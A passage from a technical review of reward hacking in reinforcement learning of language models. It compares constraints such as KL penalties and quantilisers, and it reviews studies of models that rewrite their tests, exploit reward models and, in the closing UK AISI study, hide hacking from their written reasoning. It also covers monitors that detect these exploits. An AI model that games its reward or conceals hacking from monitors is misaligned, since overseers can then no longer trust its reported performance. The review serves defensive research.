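If an exploit has a propensity of p₀, each sample contains it with probability at most p₀/q, so it first appears after at least q/p₀ samples on average. For q = 0.01 and p₀ = one in a million, that is 10,000 samples, or about 39 steps of 256 samples each. This lower bound holds regardless of how much reward the exploit earns or how many judges it fools, whereas an ensemble doesn't guarantee a minimum average wait.

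The quantiliser can shorten the average wait for the exploit's first appearance by a factor of up to 100, from a million samples under the reference policy to 10,000. The exploit also has up to a 1% chance of appearing in the first 100 samples. It cannot take over, though, because it can never exceed 0.01% of outputs, however long the quantiliser runs. A KL budget is much looser. This quantiliser diverges from the reference policy by at most 4.6 nats, but a policy with a KL limit of 4.6 nats could use the exploit in about 38% of its answers.

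The next table compares the highest share an answer can reach under each constraint if it earns 1 point more than the alternatives. These are calculations for ideal cases.

| Constraint | Exploit starting at 1 in 1,000,000 | Honest solution starting at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Value penalty, α = 0.05 | 0.002% | 2% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 10% |
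| Minimum of an ensemble, one member not fooled | Falls towards zero | Nearly 100% |
| Minimum of an ensemble, all members fooled | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An ensemble is the only one of these constraints that can hold back the exploit without also holding back the rare skill, but it works only if at least one member gives the exploit a low score. The main argument against the quantiliser is that it limits new skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limited optimisation of this kind will reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

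The floor also depends heavily on the propensity. If an exploit is 100 times as common as the developers think, the floor drops from 10,000 samples to 100, whereas the KL coefficient needed to prevent takeover rises by only half. Wong and colleagues' untrained model overwrote its tests in 0.09% of answers. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could overwrite them in up to 9% of answers, which would lower the floor to 11 samples.

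Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Suppose developers train a policy to imitate the top 1% of its outputs, then make that policy the new reference and repeat. Each round can make an exploit 100 times as common, so after three rounds a one-in-a-million exploit could be in every answer. The limits also multiply within an answer if the quantiliser chooses one token at a time. With q at 0.5, each token can become up to twice as likely, so a 20-token sequence can become about a million times as likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, also warns that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the choice of reference distribution.

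Carey tested quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed proxy reward. The quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than full optimisation in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one control task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two environments. The theory guaranteed good performance only in pinball. The quantilisers there learned from 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games. They were also neural networks trained to imitate the best examples, and such networks can produce an exploit more often than the formula allows.

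### *Pessimism's Paradox*

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can make reward hacking start earlier. They trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A larger β, as in a KL penalty, keeps the policy closer to its reference. They trained versions with three values of β, then trained each further with reinforcement learning on school maths problems, using the average score of three reward models as the proxy.

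| β in DPO | Cumulative hacking damage | Onset of hacking | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | Latest | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | Middle | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | Earliest | 2.09 |

Damage rises with β, which the paper presents as a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05. But three values have only six possible orders, so a perfect rising order would occur by chance one time in six. The paper doesn't report repeated runs at any β. It also gives only the order of the onsets, so the number of steps between them is unknown. The onset threshold was the 75th percentile of all positive gaps in the same results.

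The damage figures have a more serious problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the true reward by their values at the first step, subtract the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward, and add up the positive gaps. The gap was negative for most of training, so the true reward had grown more than the proxy by this measure. They interpret a negative gap as the proxy overestimating performance, which is backwards.

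In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3,000,000, probably because the first batch had no correct answers. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a tiny constant to the first value, about 0.00000012 in standard 32-bit arithmetic. If the first accuracy was zero, a later accuracy of 36% would give a gap of about −3,000,000. From then on, damage would show up in that run's gap almost only when accuracy returned to zero, so the run would look the safest of the three whatever the policy was doing.

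The proposed explanation is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves it in a region where the reward models are easier to exploit. But entropy, which indicates how varied the answers are, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 for all three policies. The most conservative policy's answers became slightly more varied during reinforcement learning, and they were the closest to the reward models' training data. Disagreement between the reward models rose with β, but it hardly changed between the two higher values, even though the damage more than tripled.

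The paper claims that entropy falls as β rises, but its proof ends with entropy rising, and a remark below the proof then says it falls. Neither is true in general, because as β rises the policy approaches the reference policy, which may be more or less varied than the policy that maximises the reward. The experiment also changed two things at once, because β set the strength of the penalty during both reinforcement learning and DPO.

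The result could still be right for a simpler reason. Suppose the preference data imply one point less reward for an exploit. At the DPO optimum, a β of 0.310 would cut the exploit's odds about 25-fold, but a β of 2.379 would cut them only 1.5-fold. The more conservative policy would then start reinforcement learning with the exploit about 17 times as common, and by Lyu and colleagues' fitted line, onset would come about 17 times sooner. If the preference data favoured the exploit, as they might favour long answers, a high β would delay onset instead. Nobody has tested this explanation, but measuring how likely each policy is to use the exploit before reinforcement learning would be an easy first step.

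A sound replication would vary β in DPO with the reinforcement-learning penalty fixed, then vary the penalty with β fixed. It would need enough runs at each setting to compare survival curves, and would report each onset step and each run that ended without one. Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least three seeds and five to eight values of β, although three seeds would be enough to detect only a very large difference in delay. The replication should fix the onset threshold before training and report the proxy reward and accuracy without dividing them by their first values. It should also measure accuracy on problems that the policy did not train on, since Sahoo and colleagues drew their training prompts from the benchmark's test set.

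## Whether a measured delay holds for other models and training recipes

Repeated training runs are expensive, so a developer would like to measure a constraint's delay once, on a small model, and rely on it for later runs. On one set of coding problems with one loophole, a simulator fitted to a small model's runs predicted takeover in a larger one, which is the best evidence that this could work. In other settings, changing the model or the fine-tuning data has determined whether hacking appeared within 100 steps or not at all.

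### How SimHack predicts a takeover

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict the takeover step, t50, before a run starts. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems with either the `run_tests()` loophole or the visible example tests. The 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, and all but 20 used `run_tests()`.

SimHack contains no language model. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or anything else. A simulated training step has four parts:

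1. The recipe determines which problems come up and how many rollouts each one gets.
2. SimHack draws the outcome of each rollout at random from that problem's probabilities.
3. It compares each outcome's reward with the average for the problem and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.
4. It adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those that did not come up.

The adjustment applies to log-odds. Let s be the distance that training has moved a problem's log-odds of hacking from their starting value. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, each step adds

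ρ × (A·s + b)

where ρ follows the learning rate. The term b is a direct push from the latest outcomes, and A strengthens or weakens the change so far. SimHack works out both from two sets of learned numbers, one for how strongly each problem influences the others and one for how strongly it responds. It therefore doesn't need a separate figure for each of the million or so pairs of problems.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model hacks each of two problems in 0.1% of attempts and solves each in 20%. Rewarding a hack on the first problem might raise the log-odds of hacking by 0.5 on that problem and by 0.1 on the second. At the next training step, the probability of a hack would be 0.16% on the first problem and 0.11% on the second.

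Deng and colleagues used ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the values for the influences that best explained the outcomes at each step. To predict a new recipe, they sampled the starting model to get its initial probabilities, then simulated the recipe 100 times.

### How accurate the predictions were

The main test covered eight recipes for training the 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order or number of rollouts per problem, and each had ten real runs. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five, checking the predictions against one group and using the other as a competing forecast.

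| Forecast | Average error in median t50 | Loss on the 20th percentile | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 8.3% | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the forecast put all eight recipes in the right order. The average errors are 12.9% and 26.9% without the recipe on which both forecasts had zero error.

A simulation can predict a group of runs better than other real runs do here because five runs are a small sample. When ten runs are split into two groups of five and one group hacks late, the other tends to hack early, which exaggerates the difference between them. A forecast at the centre of all ten runs would miss each group by roughly half that difference, or about 12%. SimHack's error is therefore about as low as this test could show.

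The result for the 20th percentile is weaker, though it matters more to a developer deciding when to stop. SimHack's small advantage over the real runs depends on the recipe that left the most hack-prone problems until last. Without that recipe, the real runs have the lower average loss.

SimHack's ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 245 for five real runs of a single 4-billion-parameter recipe. But SimHack also needed initial probabilities, which came from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, as many as a policy produces in twenty runs of 200 steps. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, and the same sample can be reused for every recipe that starts from that model. The paper treats the sampling as a one-time step but doesn't report how much compute it used.

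### The same model under different recipes

The runs also show that, without a simulator, a delay measured in one setup is a poor guide to the delay in another. The initial hacking rate didn't determine when takeover happened, and for a given starting model the timing depended on the order of the problems as well as the number of rollouts. Takeover happened sooner when the easiest problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. Easier problems delayed hacking in Wong and colleagues' experiments, but there the whole training set was easier, not just the early part.

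Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose the four problem orders that delayed takeover by 96.6% on average. The ordinary orders they were compared with included easy-first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. Still, reordering the same problems roughly doubled the delay with the same model and loophole. An ineffective constraint could therefore appear to double the delay if it was tested with one order and its baseline with another.

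The effects of one problem on another carried over from the smaller model to the larger one, but SimHack learns those effects separately for each problem, so it has no values for problems outside the original set. All eight recipes in the main test drew on the same problems and used the `run_tests()` loophole. For the visible-tests loophole, Deng and colleagues refitted the simulator to five small-model runs, so they didn't test whether effects learned from one loophole predict results for the other.

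Deng and colleagues don't use SimHack to predict the effect of a constraint, and they report no result for their two KL coefficients. The simulator would need one small change to handle a KL penalty, an added term −βs. In the natural-gradient model, the penalty pulls s back towards zero at a rate proportional to β. SimHack's A can have a similar effect, but it depends on differences in reward, so it vanishes when all the rollouts for each problem score the same, while the pull from a KL penalty would continue. With the added term, researchers could fit the simulator to runs with almost no penalty and check its predictions against runs with a strong one.

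### The same environment with different models

*Countdown-Code*, the number puzzle with editable tests, shows that whether and how quickly hacking emerges can depend heavily on the model. Khalifa and colleagues found that two off-the-shelf models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while six others, including the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, did not. After fine-tuning on examples that included a few hacks, most of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 models were slower, and Llama3.1-8B never learned to hack.

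They then removed the hacks from the examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. It hardly hacked during the whole run. The environment, the model family and the reinforcement-learning recipe were the same, so 1.2% of the earlier training data accounted for the difference.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three models, hacking started latest with the 5% share. In Llama-3.2-3B, it eventually reached about 80% whatever the share, so cleaner data only delayed it. In the two Qwen models, the 5% share also led to less hacking by the end of the run, at 19% and 40% compared with 45% to 52% for the larger shares.

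The number of hacks in the data mattered less than their concentration. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 187 hacks among 15,600 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The two sets also differ in the amount of honest practice, which may explain part of the gap.

Different models can also learn different exploits in the same environment. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned on data that included hacks, almost always rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which was not, changed the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could do. Locking the test file would have blocked the first exploit but not delayed the second.

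A model's ability to hack does not by itself predict the delay. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on 371 examples of exploits. Both models then found about 35% of a new set of exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

### The same exploit with different tasks

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures the delay for one planted exploit while varying the task around it. Llama-3.2-1B wrote short texts that had to satisfy rules such as "no commas", and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the model earned credit for each of seven rules it satisfied, "silver" reached half of the answers after 77 steps. It reached that level after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any credit, which it almost never managed,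 and after 47 steps when there was a single easy rule that the model already satisfied. The delay was shorter in these two cases because the bonus faces less competition when the model can't improve its score on the real task.

In another experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different bonus word in each run. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and took over after 18 steps, while "forgotten" appeared in 7.81%, five times as many, and took over after 11 steps. If the line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their maths runs applied here, a fivefold increase in exposure would have cut the delay to about a fifth, or less than four steps. A rule for converting propensity into delay may therefore hold only for the environment it was fitted to.

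Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to spread, but there is little evidence for the rarest exploits. The rarest word, "Tuesday", appeared in 0.16% of stories at the start and 47.7% by step 100. All the published starting rates are multiples of one in 640, so the 0.16% probably comes from a single story.

### Comparisons that reverse with model size

Delays may differ between small and large models, and Prime Intellect's experiments with instructions give a reason to doubt that the constraint that works best on a small model will also work best on a large one. The table shows when "silver" took over with each instruction.

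| Instruction | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 64 | Step 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | Step 41 | Step 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | Step 51 | No takeover in 100 steps |

Permission to optimise made takeover happen earlier in the smaller model but delayed it by at least 34 steps in the larger one. Each condition has only one figure, so chance could explain the reversal. The instruction about metals, which a developer might have added as a safeguard, made takeover happen earlier in both models.

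*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between training algorithms. The team trained Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The reward was 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for anything else, and a much larger model judged which answers were hacks. With GRPO, the hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at all three sizes. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, it was 67% to 68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different limits on each update, it fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 48.5% in the middle one and 45.5% in the largest.

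A team that compared the algorithms on the smallest model would have rejected DAPO, although it had the lowest hacking rate on the largest model. These results are hacking rates rather than delays, and the reward was deliberately extreme. But the algorithms may also differ in timing, since the reward on the smallest model rose fastest with RLOO, then DAPO, then GRPO.

There is no obvious way to correct a measured delay for model size. Yao and colleagues found that hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion when they used a more ordinary reward that scored only the form of the answer. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, the larger models hacked the most after the first round of fine-tuning.

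### Looking for early signs in the model itself

If delays don't carry over, a developer could try to measure the new model's propensity to exploit directly. Ordinary sampling takes a huge number of answers to find a rare exploit, so EleutherAI tried importance sampling. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on exploits, writes the first few words of a line of reasoning, and the model under study continues from there. Each resulting exploit is weighted by the probability that the model under study would write that opening, divided by the probability that the copy would. If those probabilities are one in a million and 10%, the exploit counts as 0.00001.

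The method's estimates of the exploit rate were far too low when exploits were rare. Early in the fine-tuning of GPT-OSS-20B, it estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling found 2.9 in 10,000. With 256 rollouts per step, the first rate implies an average wait of 1.3 million steps for the first exploit, and the second about 13. The method looks for exploits that follow from reasoning about how to cheat, but most early exploits followed from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code.

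The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit type later exceeded a 10% rate from ten in which it did not. This was an easy test, because eight of the ten came from models that had not trained on exploits. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies examples, so it is unclear whether the trend would predict exploits that a policy finds by itself in reinforcement learning.

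Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for warning signs of hacking during reinforcement learning. They periodically showed a model a solution while training it on coding problems, and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how to exploit a gap between the two. Two other models scored the replies. The scores rose before hacking became common, and when a checkpoint had high scores but little visible hacking, the model hacked heavily later in training.

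Both methods need a run that has already started, so a developer can use them as a warning but not as a replacement for a measured delay when choosing a constraint. Beigi and colleagues also found that a policy's history affects how quickly it hacks. Hacking declined when they switched to the true reward but returned rapidly when they restored the flawed one. A delay measured from a fresh starting model would greatly overestimate how long such a policy takes to hack.

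### Software flaws and faster attackers

As attackers in computer security have improved over the years, they have taken less time to exploit software flaws. Security firms measure "time to exploit" from the disclosure of a flaw, or the release of a patch, to the first attack that uses the flaw. According to Information Security Buzz, the average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days by 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks typically began a week before the patch came out.

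The security company Rapid7 also found a fall in the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025, and the mean from 61 to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for high-severity flaws, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week.

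The size of the fall depends on how a firm measures the time and which flaws it counts. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a broader collection of 495 exploited flaws, a third of them in website software. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers were slower by another measure, since the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

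All these averages leave out flaws that nobody has exploited. In Garrity's data, newly exploited flaws amounted to 1.4% of newly published ones, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Leaving out the unexploited flaws has the same effect as leaving out training runs that end without a takeover, so an average of three days is weak evidence of how long a typical flaw stays unexploited.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. But Pogorelec notes that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked.

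Whatever the cause, a defender who planned around the 63-day average of 2018, or around the dated inputs of McQueen and colleagues' time-to-compromise formula, would now be far too slow. In training, the model itself searches for exploits, so each new model is in effect a new attacker and may find one much sooner than a delay measured with an older model would suggest.

### Which conditions to state with a delay

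A measured delay depends on the constraint, the model, the environment and the training recipe, so "this penalty delays takeover by 100 steps" is incomplete without the other three. A ratio such as "this penalty doubles the delay" also depends on the setup. In the natural-gradient model, the same KL coefficient lengthens the delay proportionally more for a rare exploit than for a common one, so the relative gain changes with anything that changes the exploit's propensity, including the model and its fine-tuning data.

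Researchers could test how far a constraint's benefit extends by training both of Deng and colleagues' models on both loopholes, with and without the constraint. Ten runs for each of the eight combinations would take about 3,200 GPU-hours if they used as much compute on average as the existing runs. That is roughly a third of what the SimHack data took. If the constraint delayed takeover by a similar proportion in both models and with both loopholes, a developer would have some reason to expect a similar delay in a third model. If it helped in only one of the two models, the developer would have to test it on the third model directly.

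## What the delay is worth

A constraint can delay reward hacking in two ways. It can make the exploit appear later, so the policy may learn more of the real task first. It can also slow the exploit's spread once it is detectable, which gives the developers more time to respond. Some constraints do only one of these.

### The slowness test

Suppose a policy starts with a true score of 40 and gains 0.2 points per training step until hacking begins at step 100, when its score is 60. A constraint delays the onset to step 200, but the policy now gains only 0.1 points per step, so its score at onset is still 60. The constraint has doubled both the time to exploit and the compute used, and the model is no better at the task. The slowness test detects this by comparing true scores at onset instead of onset steps. The table adds two more invented constraints with the same delay.

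| Constraint | Points gained per step | Onset | True score at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | Step 100 | 60 |
| Slows learning and hacking equally | 0.1 | Step 200 | 60 |
| Slows hacking more than learning | 0.15 | Step 200 | 70 |
| Slows learning more than hacking | 0.05 | Step 200 | 50 |

If learning is steady, a constraint passes the test when it delays onset by a larger factor than it slows learning. All three constraints here double the time to onset, so each must preserve more than half of the learning speed to pass. The problem orders that Deng and colleagues chose pass only narrowly, because they nearly doubled the time to takeover but raised honest accuracy by less than 5%.

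Real learning is rarely steady and can reverse before onset. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward and a complete set as the true reward. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. Hacking reached the onset threshold (25% of answers at two consecutive evaluations) only at about step 164. Between the peak and onset, the policy increasingly wrote programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones.

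With regular checkpoints, the developers could have used the one saved around step 100. A constraint that only extended the 64 steps after that would have delayed onset without giving them a better model. A constraint would have been useful only if it had raised the peak.

A constraint that delays reward hacking should also be compared with stopping an unconstrained run early, since developers can always do that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already likened a KL penalty to early stopping. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the two directly, using a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 judged answers to two sets of prompts, and the policy stopped on the detector's signal did better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper attributes the difference to the penalty leaving the policy less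 room to improve.

If that result holds more widely, developers with a good detector should train at full speed and stop in time. But the penalty works without a detector, so it may still be the better choice for exploits that nobody knows how to detect.

Slow training can also be useful. In the reference-reset experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, more steps between resets led to a higher true reward at a given KL distance. The gradient kept shrinking after the proxy reward levelled off, and the paper links smaller gradients to a more accurate reward model. The proxy reward alone would not have shown the benefit of those extra steps.

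### Time to respond

Schwartau's rule for computer networks is that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. The same rule applies to training, where protection time runs from the first detectable exploitation to takeover.

Suppose a training step takes three minutes and an exploit needs 60 steps to go from detectable to dominant. The response window is then three hours. If the checks take 20 steps to raise an alert, two hours remain to stop the run. A script can do that in seconds, and an on-call engineer could probably do it in time. But if the team doesn't read the alert until the next morning, eight hours later, the exploit will have been dominant for six hours. Waiting until morning would require a window of at least nine hours, or 180 steps.

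This calculation excludes any delay before the exploit is detectable. If a constraint moved the first detectable exploitation from step 50 to step 500, the window would still be three hours, just as a fence outside the range of the sensors gives guards no extra time to respond.

The same number of steps can take very different amounts of time. Wong and colleagues' first LeetCode runs took about 54 seconds per step, so 60 steps would take 54 minutes. The final run in *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained an agent to do research on the web, took 70 days for 4,000 steps, or about 25 minutes per step. At that rate, 60 steps would take about 25 hours, long enough for an overnight response.

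Faster training software gives a team less time to respond. In *AgentMath* (2025), a training step for a maths agent that uses tools took 60 to 67 minutes. Better rollout scheduling cut this to 12.5 to 15 minutes without reducing the agent's accuracy. Sixty steps would have taken at least 60 hours before the change and at most 15 hours after it. A team that plans its response in hours should recalculate whenever engineers speed up training.

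Exploits can also spread much faster than in the worked example. In the CHERRL experiments on HealthBench, the use of certain words rose from 20% to 60% of outputs in 18 steps. At three minutes a step, that is 54 minutes, so an alarm that needed 20 steps would have come too late. The rigid format on VerInstruct spread much more slowly and would have left the developers at least seven hours.

The natural-gradient model suggests that a KL penalty adds much of its delay when it most helps developers respond, because the penalty grows as the exploit spreads. Suppose the developers use a monitor like the one in *Terminal Wrench*, which can read the model's reasoning, catches 82% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of other rollouts. If the alarm goes off when the monitor flags 10% of rollouts, about 6.5% of rollouts will be hacks by then. The table uses the same settings as the earlier calculations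 (Δ = 1, η = 0.1).

| Exploit's starting share | β | Steps to takeover | Steps from alarm to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 138 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 235 | 72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 69 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 85 | 37 |

For the rarer exploit, the penalty lengthens the total delay by 70% but makes the response window 2.7 times as long. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, the same penalty adds only about 6% to the total delay but makes the window about 2.6 times as long. A test that measured only the step at which the exploit takes over would miss most of this benefit. No published experiment seems to have measured the window with and without a penalty.

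Halving the learning rate also doubles the window in the natural-gradient model, so a constraint that fails the slowness test can still give the developers more time to respond. However, the whole run then takes twice as long. Pausing for five minutes every ten steps to finish the checks instead would lengthen a run with three-minute steps by only 17%.

An automatic pause can also solve the overnight problem, because the run stays paused until someone has looked at the alert. But a false alarm in the evening can waste eight hours, enough time for 160 training steps.

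### How quickly detectors find an exploit

CHERRL also includes a language-model agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking begins. The agent sees the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and counts how often that shortcut appears at different steps. Then it samples more steps around where the count starts to rise.

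According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the best version of CHERRL's agent found hacking in all six runs that contained it. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. The format run, where hacking rose gradually, accounted for 82 of those steps. Four of the six estimates fell within the range that CHERRL's thresholds allow, and the other two were five and six steps early. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by a total of 198 steps with the same underlying model and by 269 to 420 with Anthropic's models. CHERRL's agent cost about five cents per run.

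This is good evidence that an agent can work out when hacking began, but much weaker evidence that it could raise an alarm in time. The agent had the log of the whole run, so it could compare early answers with later ones that a monitor would not yet have during training. When the researchers limited its tool use, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, after the shortcut had become widespread. All six runs contained hacking, so the test cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

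People can confirm an alarm fairly reliably if it describes what to look for. Five of the CHERRL researchers rated how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers, without knowing which training step each answer came from. For 84% of the answers, at least four of the five gave the same rating.

Other developers have monitored training as it happened. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of the company's most advanced model at the time. The monitor found hacks and bugs in the coding environments that the developers could fix during the run. It did much better than a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs.

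The system in *MiMo-V2.6* responds to individual rollouts, so its reaction time is close to zero. When a grading agent confirms that a rollout is a hack, its reward becomes zero before the algorithm calculates the group average. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both versions of the model, but the true rate could be higher because this figure excludes hacks the grader missed. The developers also audited the logs offline during training for shortcuts that their earlier screening had missed.

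A response can still work after an exploit has spread, as the targeted checks by Li and colleagues did on the LeetCode problems. Li and colleagues also developed a calculation that uses the policy's starting state to predict whether a given set of checks would suppress hacking. It correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered predictions in advance. Developers could use such a calculation to test a fix before resuming a run.

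The choice of response affects how well the policy can still solve problems without hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, two other ways of correcting the rewards also reduced hacking with the same number of checks, but they left the policy about 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems.

All these responses need information that the proxy reward does not contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that the same training record can fit several different histories of true performance, because the reward does not distinguish correct answers from accepted errors. Independent audits can supply the missing information, but only for the exploits they cover. In the paper's experiments, the policy ended up hacking less when the audits covered a larger share of its initial hacks.

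Hacking can return after it declines, so a decline is not reliable evidence that the problem is over. *From Rebound to Remedy* describes two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on LeetCode problems with a test function they could rewrite. During roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own code failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they began hacking again with replacement tests that always passed. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds.

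The failed attempts came at least 15 steps before successful hacking began to rise quickly, so an alarm that counted them would have given the developers more time. Letting fewer correct answers contribute to each update shortened the honest phase. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, although Llama did. A period without hacking is therefore more reassuring if the policy is earning plenty of honest reward.

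### What the policy learns before it hacks

While hacking is still rare, a policy may be learning to exploit its evaluator as well as to do the task. Beigi and colleagues tested for this with their three questions about correctness, the tests and possible exploits. The model's skill at judging correctness passed their threshold at about step 27, its skill at predicting the tests at step 47, and its skill at explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking began 61 steps later.

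They also calculated a combined score, the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three questions. Among checkpoints with hacks in fewer than 5% of their answers, those with high combined scores had a hacking rate of 37% just 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Checkpoints that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of answers but had low scores reached only 25%. The current hacking rate therefore did not fully predict the later rate.

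The combined score passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before hacking began. In the worked example, the extra 40 steps of warning would extend the response window from three hours to five, still too short for an overnight response. The researchers describe the 0.35 threshold as descriptive, though nearby thresholds give the same ordering. A team would need to set its own threshold before training and check how often it raised false alarms.

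Beigi and colleagues tested whether this skill would disappear once hacking was no longer rewarded. They copied the model at about step 180, when 40% of its answers were hacks, and trained one copy with the true reward. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its combined score hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed proxy, and hacking passed 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

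When two of the three loopholes were closed in other copies, the model shifted to the remaining one and exploited it in 49% to 61% of its answers after 60 steps. Only a random reward brought the combined score back to its early level, and that would also stop the policy from learning the task.

Hacking may have come back quickly because the policy was still hacking in 3% of its answers when the proxy returned, rather than because it was skilled at exploiting the evaluator. That rate was probably far higher than at the start of training, and Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a higher starting rate would shorten the delay by itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare policies with equal hacking rates but different combined scores.

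Beigi and colleagues came closer to testing the cause in another experiment, where they identified and removed patterns in the model's internal activity that went with high scores on the three questions. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without the evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. But the change also reduced the number of legitimate but partial solutions that passed the incomplete tests, and it increased ordinary failures, so it removed something broader than the skill of exploiting tests.

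A model with a low hacking rate can also be quite skilled at hacking. When Beigi and colleagues trained other models the same way, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest combined score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. They suggest that its earlier safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

Nobody seems to have measured whether KL penalties and conservative objectives slow a policy's growth in skill at reward hacking or only its use of that skill. If they affect only use, a policy could finish a long run without hacking and still be ready to hack as soon as the constraint or the environment changed. Researchers could test this by asking policies the same questions during constrained and unconstrained runs, then comparing answers from points where the policies do the intended task equally well.

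### A KL penalty may make hacking harder to see

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a preliminary study of how a KL penalty affects the reasoning of models that learn to hack. The models trained on very hard coding problems with known loopholes, which they were told not to use. Those trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning was less likely to reveal it. The pattern recurred in repeated runs of one model and also appeared in a second, although the second model's reasoning often left out the hacking even without the penalty.

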